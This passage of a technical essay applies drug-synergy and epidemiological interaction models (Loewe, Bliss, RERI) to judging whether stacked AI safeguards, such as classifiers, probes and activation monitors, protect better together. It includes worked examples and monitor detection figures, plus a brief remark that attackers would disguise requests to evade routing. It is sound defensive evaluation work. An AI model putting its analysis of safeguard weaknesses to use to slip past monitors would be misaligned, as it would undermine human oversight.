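Loewe's rule gives the right result for the lowered threshold. Two doses of 0.5% make 1.0%, and the index is 0.5/1.0 + 0.5/1.0 = 1. But for the two copies, each copy runs at 0.5%, and B alone reaches 0.25 at 0.5%, so the index is 0.5/0.5 + 0.5/0.5 = 2. This looks like strong antagonism, even though neither copy interferes with the other.

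Loewe's 1927 paper describes two ways in which drugs can combine without anything unusual happening. The first is the case of the red and green pills. In the second, taking one drug does not reduce the amount needed of the other, so the isobole follows two sides of a rectangle that meet where both drugs are at their full separate doses. Two copies of a classifier behave this way, because the pair reaches a target only if at least one copy would reach it alone. The rectangle is the best-single-layer reference expressed in doses.

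Loewe chose the straight line as the standard because he assumed that drugs with a shared effect usually work together to some extent, but he used the rectangle to grade antagonism. Between the line and the rectangle, antagonism is "relative": the mixture needs higher doses than Loewe's rule predicts, but each drug is still below the dose it would need alone. A stack in this region does better than either of its layers at the same settings, so an index above 1 is not enough reason to discard it. Outside the rectangle, antagonism is "absolute", and at least one layer is at a higher dose than it would need alone.

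### A pair with an index of 0.9

Now add a classifier A, which alone needs 2.0% false refusals to cut attack success to 0.10. B alone needs 1.0%. The developer runs the two together, with A at a threshold that permits 0.8% and B at one that permits 0.5%, and attack success is again 0.10. The combination index is

0.8/2.0 + 0.5/1.0 = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9,

so the pair is synergistic under Loewe.

The combination is antagonistic under Bliss. At these settings, A alone lets through 0.30 of the attacks and B alone lets through 0.25, so Bliss predicts that 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 will get through both. The measured 0.10 is a third higher.

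We can also express Loewe's prediction as an attack success rate. At the target, 1.0% from B is equivalent to 2.0% from A, so B's 0.5% is equivalent to 1.0% from A. Adding A's own 0.8% gives 1.8%. A alone lets through 0.30 of attacks at 0.8% and 0.10 at 2.0%. If attack success falls by a constant proportion for each equal increase between those two points, A would let through about 0.12 at 1.8%, which is Loewe's prediction for the pair.

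| Reference model | Expected attack success with both layers | Measured | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.25 | 0.10 | Synergy |
| Loewe additivity | about 0.12 | 0.10 | Synergy |
| Bliss independence | 0.075 | 0.10 | Antagonism |

Loewe and Bliss give different results here because both classifiers have diminishing returns. When the developer doubles B's dose from 0.5% to 1.0%, attack success falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Under Bliss, two independent layers, each as strong as B at 0.5%, would leave only 0.0625. Loewe's prediction already accounts for the diminishing returns, so a combination can more easily outperform it. The results can also differ in the opposite direction. *Testing Additivity in Lead and Benzo[a]pyrene-induced Neurodegeneration in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2026), a study of two toxic substances in worms, illustrates an isobole that is synergistic relative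 to Bliss and antagonistic relative to an extended version of Loewe.

### How false refusals combine

Neither verdict is enough for the developer to decide whether to install the pair. B alone also reaches 0.10, where it refuses 1.0% of harmless requests. If A and B refuse different harmless requests, the pair refuses 0.8% + 0.5% = 1.3%. The pair would then produce 30% more false refusals than B alone for the same protection, even though it counts as synergistic under Loewe.

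The index doesn't reflect this because it converts doses according to how well they stop attacks. A 0.8% dose of A counts as only a 0.4% dose of B, since A needs twice as many false refusals to reach the target. But a person whose harmless request is refused is no better off if A refused it instead of B. If A and B needed the same dose D to reach the target, an index below 1 would mean that dA + dB is less than D, so the pair would refuse fewer harmless requests than either layer alone at the target. The further apart the two separate doses are, the less useful an index below 1 is for judging the burden on users.

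Whether the pair is better than B depends on how much the false refusals overlap. Take 10,000 harmless requests, of which A refuses 80 and B refuses 50 at the settings used in the pair. If either layer can block a request, the pair refuses

80 + 50 − (the number that both refuse).

The pair's false refusals can total from 80, if A refuses everything B refuses, to 130, if they share no refusals. B alone at its stricter setting refuses 100, so the pair is better only if the layers share more than 30 refusals, or 60% of the 50 that B makes in the pair. If their false refusals were independent, they would share 0.4 on average and the pair would refuse almost 130.

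An overlap of 60% is plausible. Kramár and colleagues point out that prompts for cyberattacks look very similar to common requests from people defending computer systems, so two cyber classifiers could well wrongly refuse the same harmless prompts. Overlap in the attacks they miss is a drawback, so an ideal pair would miss different attacks but wrongly refuse the same harmless requests. Such a pair may be hard to find, since classifiers different enough to miss different attacks may also make different mistakes on harmless requests.

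The calculation also assumes that each layer treats a request the same way in the pair as it does alone. In Bhowmik's study, a filter that checks an agent's stored memories wrongly dropped 2.2% of them when used alone and 1.3% in the full stack, where it judged a different set of memories. By contrast, the seven-layer stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested refused more harmless requests than they had estimated from its layers individually. A developer should therefore measure the assembled stack's false refusals directly.

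Loewe made a similar point about medicines, insisting on a separate isobole for every effect of a mixture, wanted or unwanted. Combining the sleeping drug Veronal with the painkiller phenacetin looked promising because the two were synergistic for sleep but antagonistic for lethal poisoning.

### Comparing at equal false refusals

A more direct test compares the attack success of the pair and its best single layer at the same false refusal rate. In the example, the developer would adjust both thresholds until the pair refused 1.0% of harmless requests in total, then check whether fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded. This is a fairer version of the best-single-layer reference, because the single layer can also refuse 1.0% of harmless requests. The test doesn't require a combination index, or even separate doses for the two layers.

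Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used this method in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They tested a probe and two external classifiers, one about a third the size of the other, on roughly 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the threshold for each classifier and each pair to refuse 0.1% of the chatbot conversations in the WildChat dataset. The probe paired with the larger classifier had a substantially lower attack success rate than either alone. Pairing the two external classifiers brought only a modest gain, and their scores were more closely correlated than those of the probe and the larger classifier.

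The pairs had a small advantage in this test because Cunningham and colleagues averaged the two scores in each pair using the weights that worked best on the test data itself. For the probe and the larger classifier, though, equal weights did nearly as well, so the choice of weights probably doesn't explain the result. Extra compute doesn't explain it either, because adding a probe takes almost none. For one open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small external classifier.

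Thresholds that give two safeguards the same refusal rate on one set of harmless requests may give them different rates on another. Cunningham and colleagues also compared an older system, with separate input and output classifiers, and a newer one that reads each reply together with the request. They calibrated both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on Anthropic's production traffic the older system refused 0.073% of requests and the newer one 0.038%. A combination index calculated from the WildChat figures could therefore differ from one calculated from production traffic.

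Published results from another pair of monitors are less encouraging for stacking. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compares a monitor that uses an AI agent's activations, one that uses only observable information, and a joint monitor that uses both. On 762 requests unlike those used to develop the monitors, with thresholds meant to allow at most 5% false alarms, the observable monitor caught 62.3% of the cases it should have flagged, while the activation and joint monitors each caught 70.65%. With a 10% limit, the joint monitor caught 77.4% and the activation monitor 76.6%.

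The actual false alarm rates differed from these limits. At the 5% limit, the activation monitor raised false alarms on 1.80% of harmless requests and the joint monitor on 2.06%. The joint monitor therefore raised slightly more false alarms for the same number of detections, although the difference is no more than two requests in this test. A developer who compared the joint monitor only with the observable monitor would have seen a gain of 8.3 percentage points at this limit, but the activation monitor alone achieved the same gain.

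## The dispute between the two models in pharmacology

Pharmacologists have argued for most of a century about whether Loewe or Bliss should define non-interaction. Their arguments apply to AI safeguards only by analogy. Some carry over well, but others are much weaker in this setting.

### A drug combined with itself

In the 1989 review *What is synergy?*, M. C. Berenbaum argued that Loewe's rule gives the expected effect of any combination, whatever the shapes of the dose-response curves. Under Bliss independence, a drug can count as synergistic or antagonistic with itself. Berenbaum and others who favour Loewe's rule think a definition of non-interaction should never allow this.

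The shape of the drug's dose-response curve determines whether Bliss passes this test. Suppose that each unit of a drug kills half of the cells that are still alive, so one unit leaves 50% of them and two units leave 25%. Bliss correctly predicts 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, for two portions of one unit each. Bliss and Loewe agree for exponential curves like this one. Under Bliss, the combination counts as synergistic if the second portion kills a larger fraction of the remaining cells than the first did, as with the drug in Foucquier and Guedj's example, and as antagonistic if it kills a smaller fraction.

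The same argument applies to classifier thresholds. In the example of two classifiers, classifier B lets through 0.25 of attacks at a false refusal rate of 0.5% and 0.10 at 1.0%. If a developer lowered B's threshold to move from 0.5% to 1.0% and scored the result with Bliss as two portions of 0.5%, Bliss would predict 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The actual share is higher, so the developer would find B antagonistic with itself.

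But a developer who builds a stack is usually adding a whole layer, so the equivalent test is to add a second copy of the same layer. If B is deterministic, a second copy of it changes nothing. The pair is then antagonistic under both Bliss and Loewe, and only the best-single-layer reference predicts the result. Berenbaum's argument therefore gives Loewe no advantage here. The Bliss result is even useful, because it shows that the developer shouldn't multiply the failure rates of two layers that miss the same attacks.

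### Missing curves and unequal maximum effects

Defenders of Bliss answer that Loewe's model requires too much, because it needs dose-response curves for interchangeable drugs with the same maximum effect. *Synergy detection* (Makariadou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a statistical guide written mostly by researchers at the drug company Janssen, confirms that combined drugs often have different maximum effects. It recommends software with a modified version of Loewe's model that allows for this.

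Even when the curves exist, errors in fitting them can distort the results. In *Applying Drug Synergy Metrics to Oncology Combination Screening Data*, Vlot, Aniceto and colleagues compared several reference models on a large set of cancer drug tests published by Merck. They could not calculate a Loewe score for roughly 16% of the combinations.

Merck tested 315 combinations in more than one batch, which shows how repeatable the scores are. Measurements of cell survival had correlations above 0.9 between batches. Between two of the batches, the correlation was 0.93 for Bliss scores but only 0.19 for Loewe scores. A few extreme values probably explain much of that gap, because the rank correlations were 0.83 for Bliss and 0.69 for Loewe. In another comparison of batches, Bliss and Loewe were about equally repeatable. Vlot and colleagues suspect that Loewe's instability comes from its reliance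 on fitted curves.

This practical objection is stronger for safeguards than for drugs, because a pharmacologist can dilute almost any drug, while a developer has to train more models to vary the strength of refusal training. The Loewe model therefore often can't be used for a pair that includes refusal training, however good the theoretical case for it.

Supporters of both models have also appealed to how drugs work. On a common view, Bliss suits drugs that act through separate pathways, and Loewe suits drugs that act on the same target. Critics of Bliss object that drugs are unlikely to act independently because the pathways in a cell affect one another too much. Vlot and colleagues point out that Bliss requires only statistical independence, whatever the mechanism. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015) add that little is known about whether either justification matches reality.

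Developers are better placed than pharmacologists to choose a model, because they built the system and know which layers are separate programs. But this knowledge doesn't settle the choice, since two separate classifiers can still miss the same attacks, perhaps because they were trained on similar examples.

Another argument for Bliss comes from a 2018 study by Russ and Kishony, cited by Lederer and colleagues, in which Bliss remained accurate as the number of drugs grew while Loewe lost its predictive power. This would favour Bliss for commercial stacks, which often have more than two layers. But the seven-layer stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested let through more attacks than they had estimated from the individual layers, so Bliss may not be as accurate for many safeguards as it is for many drugs.

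### The Saariselkä agreement

In 1992, researchers at a conference in Saariselkä, Finland, tried to settle the terminology. They agreed that no single reference model is best and that authors could use either model if they named it. A paper should therefore report "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe antagonism", never just "synergy" or "antagonism".

The agreement also included a warning that neither model necessarily describes how a pair of drugs works. Tang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the models to find promising combinations and then investigate the mechanism, rather than choose a model based on what they know of the mechanism.

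The naming rule would work unchanged for safeguards. We would describe PromptGuard and WildGuard, the input filters that Luo and Han tested together, as showing "synergy relative to the best single layer" and "mild Bliss antagonism", and readers could not mistake either phrase for a general verdict on the pair.

Twenty-three years after the conference, Tang and colleagues judged that the agreement had made the language clearer but had not helped researchers choose a model. Researchers were choosing by personal preference or by the habit of their field. Tang and colleagues also saw that researchers tended to favour whichever model predicts the weaker combined effect, because this makes synergy easier to find. A developer who wants to advertise a new safeguard has the same incentive.

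Tang and colleagues proposed using both models at once. Their "interaction barometer" places the measured effect of a pair on a scale marked with the effects of the two single drugs and the predictions of Bliss and Loewe. For classifiers A and B, which alone let through 0.30 and 0.25 of attacks, the scale would look like this:

| Attack success with both classifiers | Classification |
|---|---|
| Below 0.075 (better than Bliss and Loewe predict) | Strong synergy |
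| 0.075 to about 0.12 (better than Loewe predicts, worse than Bliss predicts) | Weak synergy |
| About 0.12 to 0.25 (worse than both predict, better than B alone) | Non-interaction |
| 0.25 to 0.30 (worse than B alone, better than A alone) | Weak antagonism |
| Above 0.30 (worse than either classifier alone) | Strong antagonism |

The measured rate was 0.10, so the pair shows weak synergy. If Bliss had been the more lenient model, as it is for drugs with very steep curves, the two predictions would have been in the opposite order.

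The middle category is the most debatable. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such a pair is antagonistic under both Bliss and Loewe, but they think the word is misleading for a combination that works better than either drug alone. Their view is reasonable for someone deciding whether to add a drug or a layer, but it would be dangerous in a safety case that multiplies failure rates. If A and B together let through 0.20 of attacks, the barometer would show non-interaction, although the stack would let through more than two and a half times the 0.075 obtained by multiplying their failure rates.

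### How often the models disagree

The Merck data, which cover 583 drug pairs and 39 cancer cell lines, give an idea of how often the choice of model matters in practice. Vlot and colleagues scored the pairs with Loewe, Bliss, the best single drug and a newer model, ZIP. They classed a result as synergistic or antagonistic only if its 99.9% confidence interval excluded zero, and as additive otherwise. Of 18,225 results, each for one drug pair in one cell line, 317 (1.7%) were synergistic under one model and antagonistic under another.

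This figure probably understates the problem for safeguards. Such a strict interval leaves many results in the additive class, where they cannot contradict one another. Each score also summarised a whole grid of doses. At individual dose combinations, the chance that a second model would reverse the first one's classification was as high as 38% for some pairs of models, compared with at most 10% for the summary scores. A developer who tests each layer at one setting is doing the equivalent of testing a single dose combination.

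The rule for classifying results also affects how often the models agree. Vlot and colleagues describe an analysis by Gilvary and colleagues of 3,647 drug pairs tested by the US National Cancer Institute. Gilvary's team labelled the top 5% of scores synergistic and the bottom two thirds antagonistic, regardless of their confidence intervals. With this rule, most of the labels appeared under only one model.

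In the Merck data, when Loewe and another model gave opposite verdicts, the Loewe verdict was usually antagonism. Some of these verdicts look like calculation failures. The largest outlier was a pair in which one drug, ABT-888, had no effect at any tested dose. The pair's Loewe score was about −6,000, even though the combination mostly did at least as well as either drug alone.

Vlot and colleagues recommend leaving out pairs in which one drug has no effect alone, because they reserve the word "synergy" for drugs that each have an effect. When an inactive drug makes an active one stronger, they call it potentiation. Something similar could happen with safeguards. In *NRT-Bench*, for example, an instruction to write in the structured form that suits the guardrails might stop no attacks by itself but make the guardrails more effective. Under the Bliss model, any such improvement would count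 as synergy, but a developer would learn more from a description of the mechanism.

Other disagreements are harder to dismiss. For the drugs L-778123 and MK-2206 in one cell line, the Loewe and best-single-drug models indicated synergy, while Bliss and ZIP indicated antagonism. Classifiers A and B split the older models the same way. The two drugs' dose-response curves had different slopes, which makes Loewe unreliable, but the best-single-drug result doesn't depend on slopes.

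### Comparing the models with expert labels

In 2019, Lederer and colleagues tried to determine which model is better, using two sets of drug pairs that other researchers had already labelled synergistic, antagonistic or non-interactive. One set combined the cancer drug ibrutinib with 463 other compounds. The other contained 200 combinations tested on yeast. Lederer and colleagues scored each pair under Bliss and under five versions of Loewe, then checked how well the scores ranked the pairs in the order of their labels.

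Versions of Loewe performed best on both sets. Bliss came last of the six models on the ibrutinib set and second to last on the yeast set. It gave positive scores to most pairs, including many labelled antagonistic, which made it difficult to find a threshold that separated the three classes.

This is weaker support for Loewe than it appears. The researchers who labelled the yeast set had compared each pair's isobole with the one that Loewe predicts, which gave Loewe an advantage. For the ibrutinib set, other researchers had judged the results by eye, and nobody knows what idea of non-interaction guided them. Lederer and colleagues could not explain why Bliss did so badly there. In a different test, however, Bliss scores corresponded best to which combinations later succeeded in patients, according to Vlot and colleagues' account of work by Gilvary's team.

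Labels for pairs of safeguards would have the same weakness, since the experts would need some reference model, even an unspoken one, to produce them. For a safety case, a developer can more usefully ask which reference model best predicts the attack success measured on assembled stacks.

A developer also can't use the drug studies to predict which model will be stricter. Loewe was stricter than Bliss in the Merck data and the two labelled sets, but Bliss is stricter for classifiers A and B.

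### ZIP and MuSyC

Researchers have proposed two newer models to avoid having to choose between Loewe and Bliss. Zero Interaction Potency (ZIP), introduced in 2015, combines ideas from both. It assumes that if two drugs do not interact, adding one does not change the steepness of the other's dose-response curve or its half-maximal dose, the dose that produces half of the drug's full effect.

In the Merck data, ZIP often disagreed with the older models. Vlot and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was between 0.22 and 0.28 when they compared ZIP with each of the other three models, but 0.68 between Bliss and the best-single-drug model. ZIP sometimes indicated synergy even when the combination was hardly better than one of its drugs. ZIP also needs well-fitted curves, so it would be no easier than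 Loewe to use with refusal training.

Meyer and colleagues introduced MuSyC in 2019. Their model treats a cell as being in one of four states: affected by neither drug, by the first, by the second or by both. It separates synergy of potency, where one drug reduces the required dose of the other, from synergy of efficacy, where combining the drugs increases the maximum effect.

That distinction would be useful for safeguards even without the rest of the model. A second layer might let a classifier reach the same attack success rate with fewer false refusals, or it might stop attacks that the classifier misses at every usable threshold. A single synergy score might not distinguish between these two effects.

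In 2024, Makariadou and colleagues reported that researchers still did not agree on the most suitable reference model. They list seven software packages commonly used at drug companies. Six offer the best single drug, Bliss and some form of Loewe as reference models, two also offer ZIP, and none offers MuSyC. They advise choosing a model using knowledge of the field or comparing the results of several.

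In toxicology, *Synergy and other ineffective mixture risk definitions* argues that labelling mixtures synergistic or antagonistic has influenced the public and the press but contributed little to the understanding of how chemicals act together. *Dose-Response Analysis in the Joint Action of Two Effectors* defends the concepts but rejects inferring synergy from the shape of an isobole. A developer who agrees that the labels add little can still measure the four attack success rates, which are enough to work out the verdict under each reference model that doesn't require a dose-response curve.

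### Different patients, different drugs

Palmer and Sorger (2017), in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability*, moved the discussion from laboratory cells to patients in clinical trials. Under their model of independent drug action, each patient does as well on a combination as on whichever drug works better for that patient. The group can still do much better on the combination than on either drug alone, because different patients respond to different drugs.

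The main example is a trial of two drugs for melanoma, a skin cancer. Tumours shrank by at least 30% in 24% of patients on ipilimumab and 54% on nivolumab. If responses to the two drugs are independent, 0.76 × 0.46, or about 35%, of patients should respond to neither. The remaining 65% should respond to at least one, and 65% of patients on the combination did respond.

Palmer and Sorger made the same comparison for the time until the cancer progressed. For each simulated patient, they drew one time from the ipilimumab group and one from the nivolumab group, then kept the longer. The median was about 14 months when the times were uncorrelated and about 13 months with a weak correlation of 0.25, which was close to the actual result for the combination. The medians for the single drugs were 3 and 7 months.

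Patients in a trial usually receive only one of the treatments, so the correlation is hard to measure directly. Researchers can measure it by transplanting pieces of one patient's tumour into several mice and giving each mouse a different drug. Palmer and Sorger used data from tumours of 277 patients. The correlation averaged 0.37 between drugs and 0.51 between drugs with related targets. Among 41 stomach tumours, 27% went at least three months without progressing on one drug and 17% did on another. If each tumour had received the better of the two drugs, 41% would have gone that long without progressing, so hardly any tumours did well on both.

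In most of these experiments, real combinations did about as well as independent action predicted. Among the exceptions, melanomas treated with binimetinib and ribociclib took five times as long to progress as predicted, which suggests true synergy. According to the trade publication BioWorld, Palmer and Sorger also re-analysed 15 clinical trials and could explain most of the benefits without synergy. In one trial that they could not explain this way, two drugs for pancreatic cancer gave a median of 4.2 months, compared with a predicted 2.0.

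Independent drug action carries over to safeguards more directly than any other argument in this dispute, with attacks in place of patients. If two layers can each block an attack, and neither changes what the other receives or does, the pair stops exactly the attacks that at least one layer would stop alone. The pair can therefore stop many more attacks in a set than either layer alone, even though on each attack it does only as well as the better layer for that attack.

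For the same reason, beating the Bliss prediction does not establish that two safeguards interact. In the invented example, refusal training and the output classifier may have beaten it only because each tended to catch what the other missed. This would still count as synergy under the Bliss model, but under Palmer and Sorger's model it would not require any interaction. To tell which explanation is right, a developer needs each layer's result on each attack as well as the overall rates.

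Independent action also implies that a combination makes up for not knowing which drug a patient needs. In the mouse data, the best single drug for each tumour, chosen with hindsight, did as well as the best combination. By analogy, a system that could always send a request to the right classifier would be as safe as one that ran every classifier on every request, and it would probably refuse fewer harmless requests. But an attacker would try to disguise the request so that it went to the wrong classifier.

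### Later tests of independent drug action

Later work from Palmer's group supports the claim that synergy is rare in approved treatments, but it uses a different reference model. In *Additivity, Not Synergy, Underlies the Efficacy of Current Combination Regimens*, Schlachter, Miller and colleagues (2026) add the two progression times drawn for each simulated patient, whereas the 2017 study kept only the longer one. They subtract about two months from the total, because a patient whose cancer has progressed by the first scan has had no benefit. A patient with 8 months on one drug and 5 on the other would get 11 months under this model and 8 under independent action.

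Schlachter and colleagues applied the method to five large trials in cancer of the urinary tract. Three combinations matched the sum, two did significantly worse and none did better. They also cite a 2023 study by Hwangbo and colleagues, which used the same method on combinations approved in the US for advanced cancer from 1995 to 2020. In that study, 95% of the combinations did no better than the sum, and 27% did significantly worse.

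These results don't show that each patient benefits from only one drug. A combination that matches the sum of two times has usually done better than independent action predicts, so both drugs may have helped the same patients. A combination that falls short of the sum may still do better than independent action predicts. Both studies can report "no synergy", but a combination has to do better to count as synergistic in the 2026 study.

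The data also have limits. Schlachter and colleagues often had to use single-drug results from previously treated patients. They argue that this would make a drug look weaker than it is and so make synergy easier to find, which strengthens a finding of no synergy. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* cautions that survival data from trials are often not enough to establish additivity, synergy or antagonism. Still, the review *Lessons learned from 20 years of preclinical testing in pediatric cancers* finds the evidence for additivity convincing and describes well-documented synergy in successful treatments as rare.

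A drug combination can be powerful without synergy. *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing*, a study of a lymphoma treatment, gives the example of two drugs that each kill 99% of cancer cells. If the survivors overlap only by chance, the pair kills 99.99%. This gives developers a reason to look for strong layers with different weaknesses rather than insist on synergy.

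The trials also show that replacing one component with a similar one can change how a combination behaves. Two of the five trials tested an immunotherapy drug with chemotherapy based on either cisplatin or carboplatin, which are similar platinum compounds. The combinations with cisplatin matched the sum of the separate times, but those with carboplatin fell significantly short, even though the prediction already accounted for carboplatin's own performance. A developer who replaces one classifier with a similar one would be wise to measure the stack again.

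Schlachter and colleagues added times instead of multiplying hazard ratios because a hazard ratio depends on the control treatment as well as the drug. Trials usually report this ratio, which compares the rate of progression or death on the drug with the rate on the control. Multiplying the ratios can therefore give different predictions for the same two drugs when the earlier trials used different controls. The fraction of attacks that a layer lets through is also a ratio, with the undefended model as the control, which is another reason not to use figures from a different system.

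## Additive and multiplicative scales in epidemiology

Epidemiologists often know only whether people were exposed to something, so they rarely have the dose-response curves that Loewe's rule requires. They disagree about whether to compare risks by subtraction (the additive scale) or by division (the multiplicative scale). For attack success rates, the multiplicative scale gives the Bliss prediction.

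### Smoking, asbestos and lung cancer

The classic example is the effect of smoking and asbestos exposure, separately and together, on lung cancer. Thompson and Zhao (2023), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, reconstructed data from a 1979 study by Hammond and colleagues, which compared 17,800 asbestos workers with 73,763 other workers. VanderWeele and Knol use a 1986 study by Hilt and colleagues. The table gives both sets of results per 100,000 people, with the rates each scale predicts for people with both exposures.

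| Exposure | Hammond: deaths from lung cancer | Hilt: risk of lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.3 | 110 |
| Asbestos only | 54.6 | 670 |
| Smoking only | 121.0 | 950 |
| Both, expected on the additive scale | 164.3 | 1,510 |
| Both, expected on the multiplicative scale | about 585 | about 5,790 |
| Both, measured | 601.9 | 4,500 |

In the Hammond data, asbestos alone adds 43.3 deaths to the baseline of 11.3, and smoking alone adds 109.7. For both together, the additive scale predicts 11.3 + 43.3 + 109.7 = 164.3 deaths. Asbestos alone multiplies the baseline by 4.8 and smoking alone multiplies it by 10.7, so the multiplicative scale predicts about 52 times the baseline for both together.

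The measured rate is far above the additive prediction. Epidemiologists call this synergy, which is undesirable here because the exposures do more harm together than expected. On the multiplicative scale, Thompson and Zhao found no detectable interaction. In the Hilt data, the measured risk falls between the two predictions, so smoking and asbestos are synergistic on the additive scale and antagonistic on the multiplicative scale.

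In the notation used for Bliss independence, the multiplicative prediction minus the additive one is

(p10 − p00)(p01 − p00) / p00.

This gap is zero only if at least one factor has no effect on its own. Two factors that each have an effect must therefore interact on at least one of the scales, and VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is relatively uninteresting. If two safeguards each lower attack success, both differences are negative and their product is positive. The additive scale therefore always predicts a lower attack success rate than Bliss, so it sets a harder standard for a stack to meet. In the invented example of refusal training and an output classifier, the gap is 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.20.

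Some studies can estimate only ratios of risks. Epidemiologists can still test for additivity with the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

RERI = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1.

Each RR is a risk ratio, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the group with neither exposure. A RERI of zero means the effects are additive. For the Hammond data, RERI is 53.27 − 4.83 − 10.71 + 1, or about 38.7, so the deaths beyond the additive prediction, 437.6 per 100,000, are 38.7 times the baseline rate. For the Hilt data, RERI is 27.2.

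Thompson and Zhao prefer to report the 437.6 directly. This figure is the interaction contrast, p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, and readers can understand it as a number of deaths. The size of RERI is harder to interpret because it depends on the baseline risk. In VanderWeele and Knol's example, the interaction contrast is 0.02 for both men and women, but RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women because the women's baseline risk is half as high.

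### Where an intervention prevents most cases

The main argument for the additive scale is that it shows where an intervention would prevent the most disease. In the Hilt data, removing asbestos would prevent 35.5 cases per 1,000 exposed smokers but only 5.6 per 1,000 exposed non-smokers. Yet asbestos multiplies the risk by more in non-smokers (6.1) than in smokers (4.7), so a health department that followed the ratios would start with the non-smokers and prevent fewer cancers.

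Ratios can also be falsely reassuring. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of blood clots in the veins by about the same amount in women with and without a genetic variant called factor V Leiden, so there is almost no interaction on the multiplicative scale. But women with the variant start from a risk about seven times as high. As VanderWeele and Knol explain, the same relative increase therefore causes many more additional clots per woman in that group.

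The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman and colleagues defended the additive scale on these grounds in 1980. Pearce and Greenland (2023) write in *On causal and preventive interdependence* that the argument applies insofar as the cost of a decision corresponds to the number of cases it causes or prevents. By 2007, the STROBE guidelines for reporting observational studies described a consensus in favour of the additive scale for public health and clinical decisions. Yet VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which 61% assessed interaction but only one reported an additive measure of it.

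The invented example shows the same conflict. Out of 1,000 attacks, the output classifier prevents 400 successes on the untuned model, which has no refusal training, and 250 on the tuned model. That is a 50% reduction in attack success on the untuned model but a 62.5% reduction on the tuned one.

Suppose a developer runs both models as separate products, each facing 1,000 attacks, and can add the classifier to only one. With no classifier, 1,200 attacks succeed in total. Adding it to the tuned model reduces the total to 950, while adding it to the untuned model reduces it to 800. The classifier is better used on the untuned model, even though the percentage reduction is smaller for that model.

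This conclusion depends on how many attacks each product receives and how much harm a successful attack does. If the tuned model faced twice as many attacks, the classifier would prevent 500 successes on that model and 400 on the untuned one. A developer who can afford the classifier for both products does not have to choose between them.

### The case for ratios

The main argument for the multiplicative scale is that ratios may change less from one population to another. VanderWeele and Knol cite a study of 125 meta-analyses. The effect varied detectably between the combined studies in 47% of the meta-analyses when measured as a difference in risk, but in only 35% when measured as an odds ratio. VanderWeele and Knol caution that ratios may look more stable only because variation in them is harder to detect.

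There is reason to expect something similar for safeguards. Suppose the developer wants to predict how the classifier will perform on new attacks, only 8% of which succeed against the untuned model. The classifier can't reduce attack success by 40 percentage points again. It could halve the rate again, to 4%, though the ratio won't necessarily stay the same.

Ratios can also show what a cause acts on. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that smoking was much more strongly related to lung cancer than to other diseases in relative terms, whereas the relations looked similar in absolute terms. Likewise, if a classifier cuts the success rate of one type of attack from 2% to zero and that of another from 50% to 48%, both rates fall by two percentage points, and only the ratios show that the classifier specialises in the first type.

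The multiplicative scale is probably common more because it is statistically convenient than because of either argument. Models of risk differences can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, and software may fail to fit them when researchers include other variables. Logistic regression avoids this problem, but it doesn't test Bliss independence.

Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) note in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice* that neither data nor model fit can determine the appropriate scale. Here, an additive, log-linear or logistic model with an interaction term reproduces all four attack success rates exactly, so the models fit equally well and differ only in the interaction they estimate.

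Both papers recommend assessing interaction on both scales, which is easy if a developer publishes all four rates. If the developer published only the reductions of 50% and 62.5%, readers could calculate the ratio for testing Bliss independence, 0.375 / 0.50 = 0.75, but not the interaction contrast.

### Coding safeguards as present or missing

Epidemiologists developed RERI for exposures that raise risk, but safeguards lower it. A developer can either treat each layer as an exposure, with the undefended model as the baseline, or treat each missing layer as an exposure, with the fully protected system as the baseline.

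The choice matters for another common measure, the synergy index:

S = (RR11 − 1) / [(RR10 − 1) + (RR01 − 1)].

For harmful exposures, a RERI above 0 and a synergy index above 1 both mean that the combined effect is more than additive. For protective exposures, the denominator of the index is negative, which reverses its meaning. The invented example gives these results:

| Measure | Exposure is a layer being present | Exposure is a layer being missing |
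|---|---|---|
| Baseline attack success | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Risk ratio for each exposure alone | 0.50 | 2.67 |
| Risk ratio for both exposures | 0.19 | 5.33 |
| RERI | +0.19 | +1.0 |
| Synergy index | 0.81 | 1.3 |

When safeguard layers are coded as exposures, the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) appears to indicate synergy, while the synergy index appears to indicate antagonism. The two measures agree when the absence of each layer is coded as the exposure instead. VanderWeele and Knol recommend this kind of recoding so that neither exposure is protective in the absence of the other. The developer has to recode both layers, because recoding only one would make the interaction contrast negative.

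The RERI of +1.0 means that losing both layers raises attack success by more than the sum of the increases from losing each alone. Removing either layer from the full stack raises attack success by 0.25, so removing both should raise it by 0.50 on the additive scale, but the actual increase is 0.65. The safeguards' protective effects are less than additive, although the positive RERI is easy to misread as synergy between them. Each layer alone lowers attack success by 0.40, and together they lower it by 0.65 instead of 0.80.

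The value of 1.0 also doesn't indicate how many attacks the full stack lets through. The separate reductions add up to exactly the undefended rate, so the interaction contrast equals the full stack's attack success rate. Dividing the contrast by that rate gives 1.0 whether the stack lets through 1% of attacks or 39%. The contrast itself is more useful because it shows that 150 more attacks per 1,000 succeed than the additive scale predicts.

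Strong safeguards often cannot be additive. If two layers each cut attack success by more than half, their reductions add up to more than the undefended rate, but attack success cannot fall below zero. Two such layers will always be less than additive, so this result is no evidence that they interfere with each other. Smoking and asbestos don't have this problem because lung cancer is rare enough that the increases in risk can add up without exceeding 100%.

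### From synergy to crossover

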